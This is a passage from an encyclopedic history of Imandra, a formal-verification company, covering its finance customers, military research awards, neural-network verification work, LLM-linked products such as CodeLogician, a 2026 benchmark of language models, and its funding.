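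Company employees described such an audit to Basar (2019) for *Imandra Explains “Black-Box” Financial Algos*. The software compared every decision of the live system with the verified design and flagged any difference. The founders had proposed this remedy in the UBS case study. A bank could also use the results to explain to clients why their orders had a certain place in the queue, and to recommend changes that would help them trade.

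The other customers named in these years also came from finance. Passmore and colleagues list Itiviti, which made trading software, and OneChronos, which runs a trading venue. In January 2021 the company announced a partnership with Itiviti to speed up FIX onboarding, which involves connecting a new trading partner and testing that both sides handle each other's messages correctly. In 2026, *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* named Goldman Sachs, Broadridge and Citi as firms using the engine in production for finance.

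### Robots, vehicles and reinforcement learning

The 2019 investment announcement said that the company had "expanded into robotics, autonomous vehicles and reinforcement learning" since the cloud release. The University of Edinburgh repeated this in its notice, but also wrote that Passmore and his colleagues were "planning to move towards new applications", which fits the evidence better.

The evidence of Imandra's work in robotics consists of blog posts. The company published one on creating safe robots in July 2018 and another in August on an interface to Robot OS, a widely used framework for robot software. Programs written for Robot OS exchange messages, like the trading systems that the company already modelled. The interface worked, but the company did not announce a robotics customer.

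Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, also first appeared in a July 2018 post. Another post, in September 2019, covered a tool called PyIDF and the variety of experiences that a program learns from. These posts, too, describe the company's own experiments.

The evidence for a move into autonomous vehicles is weaker still. In June 2019 the company released its region decomposition feature to the public. In a statement quoted by Basar, Ignatovich explained that a vehicle has a virtually infinite set of possible states, which the feature would let an engineer explore. He did not name a manufacturer that was using it. *Formal Verification of Financial Infrastructure with Imandra* (Passmore, 2024) mentions self-driving cars, robotics and reinforcement learning only in a list of examples that users could try online, and the rest of the talk is about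 financial markets.

### Military contracts and neural networks

The US military paid for work outside finance through three known research awards. The largest, *Advances in automated reasoning for rigorous analysis of ML/AI algorithms with Imandra*, was worth $147,312 and ran from November 2019 to April 2020. It came from the Navy, which wanted ways to analyse machine-learning algorithms. The Air Force made two smaller awards for more general uses of the engine, one of $46,933 before 2020, recorded under the title *Imandra*, and one of $45,387 in 2020.

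All three were first-phase awards from a programme that funds research by small businesses, and none of the records lists a second phase. When the journalist Todd Feathers requested the Navy's contracts with the company (*Imandra contracts and audits*, 2021), the Navy confirmed a further purchase order from 2020. The OCaml case study claims that the Navy and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, use the engine to verify critical infrastructure, but the awards are evidence only of paid research.

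In the Navy proposal, the company said it had already begun to verify ReLU networks, a common type of neural network. Each unit in such a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum or zero, whichever is larger. Each unit therefore acts like a two-way branch in a program, so an engine built to analyse branching programs can in principle analyse the whole network. The difficulty is that a network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of branches, which is more than a million for 20 units.

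This work led to published research with Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh. *CheckINN* (Desmartin, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2022) presented a library that represents neural networks in the engine's language. Specialised solvers usually handle only one kind of property each, and the researchers wanted one system in which to study several kinds and verify a network as part of a larger machine. A companion paper, *Neural Networks in Imandra* (2022), examined how to represent the matrices that hold a network's weights.

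Later research used the engine differently. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024), a specialised solver such as Marabou finds the proof, and a checker written in the engine's language confirms it. Fast solvers are complicated and may contain bugs. If a simpler checker that researchers have proved correct accepts the solver's proof, the user no longer has to trust the solver. These papers report technical results but no commercial user.

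The company next expanded into systems engineering. Engineers use SysML v2, a modelling language, to describe the parts and behaviour of a complex system, such as an aircraft, before building it. The Object Management Group, a standards body, approved a beta version in mid-2023, and between August and November the company published a three-part series on applying automated reasoning to it. SysML v2 suited the engine because engineers can write their models as text with defined meanings, which software can translate into logic more easily than a diagram. The company demonstrated its work to the group's specialists in formal methods in March 2024, but did not announce a customer for it.

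## Reasoning tools for language models, 2023 to 2026

On 7 July 2023, Imandra published a video about automated reasoning for large language models. Its undated web page *Trustworthy AI* calls automated reasoning "the logical complement to LLMs". Imandra argues for combining the two because a language model can produce a wrong program or a faulty argument that reads as fluently as a correct one. In 2024, Ignatovich said that "LLMs are good at translation and bad at reasoning" and that automated reasoning has the opposite strengths. On this view, the language model should translate a problem into logic, leave the reasoning to a separate engine, and put the result back into ordinary words.

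The founders had always wanted to sell to engineers with no training in logic, but the engine could do nothing until somebody wrote a model in IML. If a language model could write that code, developers could use the engine without learning IML.

### From a FIX assistant to a platform

The first product to use this approach was FIX Wizard, which Imandra launched on 22 April 2024 as an assistant for firms connecting to a bank's or venue's trading system (Imandra, 2024). FIX Wizard combines a language model with a logical model of the connection. It answers questions about the connection's rules, finds out why a client's messages fail, and reports several faults at once. It was part of Imandra Connectivity, a suite for banks and trading firms.

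Imandra launched ImandraX, a new version of its engine, on 25 February 2025, at first only for selected partners. Imandra (2025) said that it divided inputs into regions more than four times as fast as before, and that users could run several proofs at once from a widely used code editor. AI agents could call it through a Python interface. The company had also used it to build the first formal model of IEEE P3109, a planned standard for the very short floating-point numbers that neural networks use to save memory. Moore had done similar floating-point work for AMD 30 years earlier.

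A month later, on 26 March, Imandra (2025) announced CodeLogician, an agent that uses a language model to translate source code into IML and then analyses the result with ImandraX. Selected partners got access first, and everyone else could join a waiting list. ImandraX analyses the program, not the language model's internal workings, although SiliconANGLE's launch report, *Imandra's new AI coding assistant CodeLogician uses 'reasoning' to guarantee the accuracy* (2025), described the analysis as a way to understand what the language model is thinking. The company promised versions for Java and COBOL, but the tool still accepted only Python when Lin, Abdallah and colleagues described it in *Imandra CodeLogician* (2026). All eight, including both founders, worked for the company.

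Imandra launched Imandra Universe, the first of these products open to anyone with an access key, on 4 June 2025. It connects assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Cursor to reasoning tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving language models access to outside software. In the company's example, an assistant planning an event with many steps may overlook a constraint. With Imandra Universe, it can send the constraints to a solver and get back a plan that meets them all. The platform also offers tools from other developers, including the free theorem prover Prover9 and Gamma, a Budapest university's system for checking SysML models.

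Many systems have no complete specification to check them against. SpecLogician is meant to build one gradually from tests, logs and records of the system's behaviour. In February 2026, Lin and colleagues called it ongoing work. It was on the company's home page by December, although its launch date is unclear. By then Imandra also offered a free plan for CodeLogician, which any developer could install with one command.

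### One program through CodeLogician

Lin and colleagues illustrate the process with a small function that sets a customer's discount. A premium customer gets 20 on an order above 100 and 10 on a smaller one. A standard customer gets 10 and 0 on the same orders.

In the first step, autoformalization, the language model rewrites the Python program in IML. It has to give every value a fixed type, turn loops into recursive functions and make hidden changes of state explicit. ImandraX rejects the IML code if a definition is missing, the types conflict or it cannot prove that a function terminates. The agent then uses the error message to try again, or asks the user for help.

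Once the engine accepts the model, the developer can pose a verification goal, such as that a premium customer never gets a smaller discount than a standard customer on an order of the same size. The engine can prove this by checking two cases. On orders above 100, the premium discount is 20 and the standard discount is 10, and on all other orders they are 10 and 0. If the developer instead claims that every premium order gets a larger discount than every standard order, the engine can return a counterexample, such as a premium order of 100 and a standard order of 101, which both get a discount of 10.

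The developer can also ask for a complete list of the function's behaviours without stating a goal. Region decomposition divides the possible orders into four groups.

| Customer | Amount | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100 or less | 0 |
| Standard | 101 or more | 10 |
| Premium | 100 or less | 10 |
| Premium | 101 or more | 20 |

The engine then picks a sample order from each region, and another program turns the samples into Python tests. For standard customers, the tests check that an order of 0 gets no discount and an order of 101 gets a discount of 10. These tests cover each behaviour but don't check every boundary. If a programmer later gave the discount to orders of 100 or more, instead of more than 100, the result would change only for an order of exactly 100, and both tests would still pass.

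Programs also call code that CodeLogician cannot access, such as an outside library. The tool can represent such a call as an opaque function, which has a type but no definition, so a proof has to hold whatever value the call returns. Users can add assumptions about the value, and the proof then depends on them. For a whole project, CodeLogician translates files in dependency order, starting with those that rely on no others. When a file changes, the tool redoes only the affected translations.

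### The translation problem

The main weakness of this approach is that the engine proves facts about the IML model, which may not match the program. In the discount example, the model treats amounts as whole numbers, so the engine can prove that no standard order below 101 earns a discount. If the Python program also receives amounts such as 100.50, the proof is still valid for the model, but its conclusion is false for the program.

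The company aims for functional equivalence, meaning the model and the program give the same outputs for the same inputs at the chosen level of detail. Lin and colleagues argue that a person can check this using the list of regions, because it describes every behaviour of the model. A developer can also run the generated tests on the original program, much as the founders proposed for trading venues in 2015. These checks can expose a bad translation but can't prove that a translation is good. For instance, the tests in the discount example would contain only whole numbers because they come from the model.

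This problem extends beyond Imandra. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) of Runtime Verification, another company in the field, make the same point about proofs written by language models. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing the right model and specification.

One of the company's own case studies concerns orders that expire at a set time, in a version of the London Stock Exchange's rules that Imandra had extended. If an order's time runs out during an auction, the exchange must keep it until the auction's trades have taken place. The program did this by delaying expiry until one clock tick after the scheduled end of the auction. But another feature could extend the auction, and the engine found that with an extension of one tick, the order expired in the same tick as the trades. Testers miss this kind of bug because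 each feature works by itself.

However, the verification goal was only that the two events never coincide. With an extension of five ticks, the order in the counterexample would expire four ticks before the trades. That breaks the exchange's rule more seriously but doesn't violate the goal.

Another case study examines a program that nets payments, so that firms that owe each other money settle only the difference. The goal was that netting never increases the total exposure. The engine returned a counterexample with a payment of −10,834, and Lin and colleagues say the net exposure is then 21,668, twice the original amount. This assumes two parties, but in the counterexample the payer and receiver have the same blank name, so the two entries cancel and the net exposure is zero. The goal instead fails because the program adds up the original payments with their signs and gets a negative total.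 The full program in the paper would reject this payment before netting it, perhaps because it is a partly corrected version.

A third study, of the London Stock Exchange's fees, contains an error in the prose around the verified results. For a £1,000 trade with a minimum fee of 11p, it gives an effective rate of 11 basis points (hundredths of a per cent), or 24 times the stated rate. The correct figures are 1.1 basis points and about 2.4 times. Users therefore have to check the explanations around a proof as carefully as the translation, although the error does not cast doubt on the engine's proofs.

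### The 2026 benchmark

Lin and colleagues first released their paper in January 2026, together with code-logic-bench, a benchmark of 50 Python programs. The programs imitate real systems, such as a warehouse controller, an options trader and a nuclear reactor's safety system. Each comes with three questions, typically about how many distinct behaviours the program has, when a certain behaviour occurs and whether a safety property always holds.

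Five language models answered from the source code alone: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1. Four other models graded the answers on seven measures, each from 0 to 1, and the researchers averaged the grades.

| Measure | What it assesses | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| State space estimation | Number of distinct behaviours | 0.186 |
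| Coverage completeness | Share of behaviours identified | 0.490 |
| Edge case detection | Share of unusual cases identified | 0.597 |
| Outcome precision | Exactness of the stated conditions | 0.613 |
| Direction accuracy | Correctness of the conclusion | 0.635 |
| Decision boundary clarity | Share of exact thresholds identified | 0.695 |
| Control flow understanding | Grasp of the program's branches | 0.746 |

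The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 0.601, and the others scored as low as about 0.53. CodeLogician closes a gap of 41 to 47 percentage points according to the abstract, or 40 to 47 according to the results section. Both ranges compare the language models with a perfect score of 1.0 for CodeLogician, which was guaranteed because the researchers used its answers as the correct ones. The benchmark therefore measures how far unaided language models depart from the tool's answers, but not how often the tool mistranslates a program.

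The language models had trouble counting the scenarios in one of the 50 programs, which approves transport routes. Asked how many distinct scenarios there were for sea transport under political tension, GPT-5.2 answered 3, Gemini answered 60, and the others answered 14 or 15, while the engine counted 117. Most of the models multiplied categories, such as three levels of tension by five kinds of weather, and ignored numerical thresholds that divide the cases further. However, the question didn't define a distinct scenario, and the engine's count depends partly on which functions the user tells it to treat as indivisible.

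These counts are also scored severely. If an answer differs from the engine's count by d, its score is 1/(1 + log₂(d + 1)). Gemini's answer, which is wrong by a factor of two, scores 0.15, and GPT-5.2's, which is wrong by a factor of 39, scores 0.13. Even an answer of 114 would score only 0.33. Without this measure, the average score across the five models would rise from about 0.57 to 0.63.

The other two questions about the program are more informative. All five models correctly identified the two situations in which the program rejects ordinary air cargo, because the conditions are written plainly in the code. The last question was whether valuable and urgent air cargo always triggers emergency routing, which requires any three of four conditions. It does, because value and urgency satisfy two conditions and a journey of under 72 hours satisfies a third. An air journey takes 8 hours, or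 at most 24 in bad weather. GPT-5.2 and Gemini got this right, Grok got it wrong, and Claude Opus 4.5 first answered wrongly and then corrected itself. This is good evidence that the models of late 2025 were unreliable at such reasoning, but much weaker support for the paper's claim that the limitations are fundamental to how language models work.

The company built the tool and the benchmark, and chose the questions. It has published the data and code, so others can repeat the test. A fairer comparison would use the much newer language models released since, and let them run the programs or use a different prover, as coding agents now can.

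### Language models that write proofs

Later work has challenged the idea that language models should translate and leave the reasoning to an engine. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. In such work, the language model does much of the reasoning, and a separate program checks it. The proofs concerned the compiled code that a computer runs, which avoids translating source code into a separate model. This approach still requires an accurate definition of the machine's instructions, as Imandra Contracts did in 2016. CodeLogician doesn't attempt proofs about compiled code, because Lin and colleagues designed it for business logic and the interaction of larger components.

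In *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, Fonseca reports that Harmonic, another AI company, also applied its agent Aristotle to both software and hardware in 2026. The agent fixed bugs in a C library for arithmetic on very large numbers and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original. Fonseca also lists &Truth, a new company that plans to use Lean, a widely used proof checker, to prove AI-generated software correct.

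Imandra's advantage over these rivals is that its engine automatically finds counterexamples and lists a program's behaviours, which helps even developers who have no theorem in mind. But language models have become much better at the work Imandra proposed to do for them, which puts it at a disadvantage. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise some of Anthropic's software, mostly in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. If specification is now harder than proof, SpecLogician may matter more to Imandra's future than a faster prover.

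Amazon offers a similar combination of language models and logic to far more customers. In August 2025 it announced a feature that uses automated reasoning to check a language model's answers, and claimed that the feature identifies correct answers with up to 99 per cent accuracy. In an interview for PYMNTS's *Startup Brings Mathematical Precision to Amazon's Gen AI*, Passmore welcomed this as a sign of where the field was going. He also claimed that about 60 per cent of AI-generated code contains bugs, and that CodeLogician can make 96 per cent of the code correct within three rounds of revision. No experiment in the 2026 paper tests either figure.

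### Exchanges and banks

Imandra continued its finance business throughout this period. In February 2024 it announced "significant traction" among European exchanges, and a week later it announced that it had been certified to ISO 27001, an information security standard. That April it still called Imandra Markets its flagship product. The founders had planned Imandra Markets in 2016 as a kind of app store for specifications, but by then it had become a set of services for designing, testing and auditing trading venues.

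The company's description of itself changed faster than its customer base. In its announcements of February and March 2025, the company still named Imandra Markets and Imandra Connectivity. In the June announcement of Imandra Universe, it described itself as bringing reasoning to AI systems, without naming either. Yet the only customer quoted in that announcement was the head of BTON, who discussed integrating Imandra's tools into his company's infrastructure. All three case studies in the 2026 paper also came from finance.

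Passmore told PYMNTS that connecting a new trading partner by FIX had sometimes taken more than six months and now took three days. This is the company's own estimate, and it compares the new method with the slowest cases of the old one. PYMNTS also reported that Citi had led the latest investment round. Because Citi is an investor as well as a reported user, its use of the engine is a less independent endorsement.

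### Money and ownership

By the time of that interview, in the second half of 2025, the company had raised $23 million, most of it since the 2019 seed round. The accounts of its British affiliate, Aesthetic Integration, show only part of how it was spending the money. During 2024 the affiliate grew from 10 employees to 25, and its net liabilities rose by £1.33 million. It probably owes most of its debts to the American company. At the end of the year it had about £14,000 in the bank.

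The British company has since filed accounts for 2025. A commercial record of Aesthetic Integration from May 2026 lists current assets of about £212,000 and 10 employees, which would mean the staff had shrunk by more than half. But the record carries a warning that its numbers may be inaccurate, and 10 is also the figure for 2023, so the employee count may be out of date.

IQ Capital, one of the investors in the 2019 round, marks the company as "exited" on its page *Imandra*. This suggests that IQ Capital no longer holds a stake, but not necessarily that anyone bought the company, because a fund can also sell its shares to another investor. The British filings give some evidence against a sale before May 2026, when the company confirmed its details without changes. The record still showed two individual owners resident in the United States, which matches the founders. In December 2026 Imandra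 was still selling CodeLogician under its own name.
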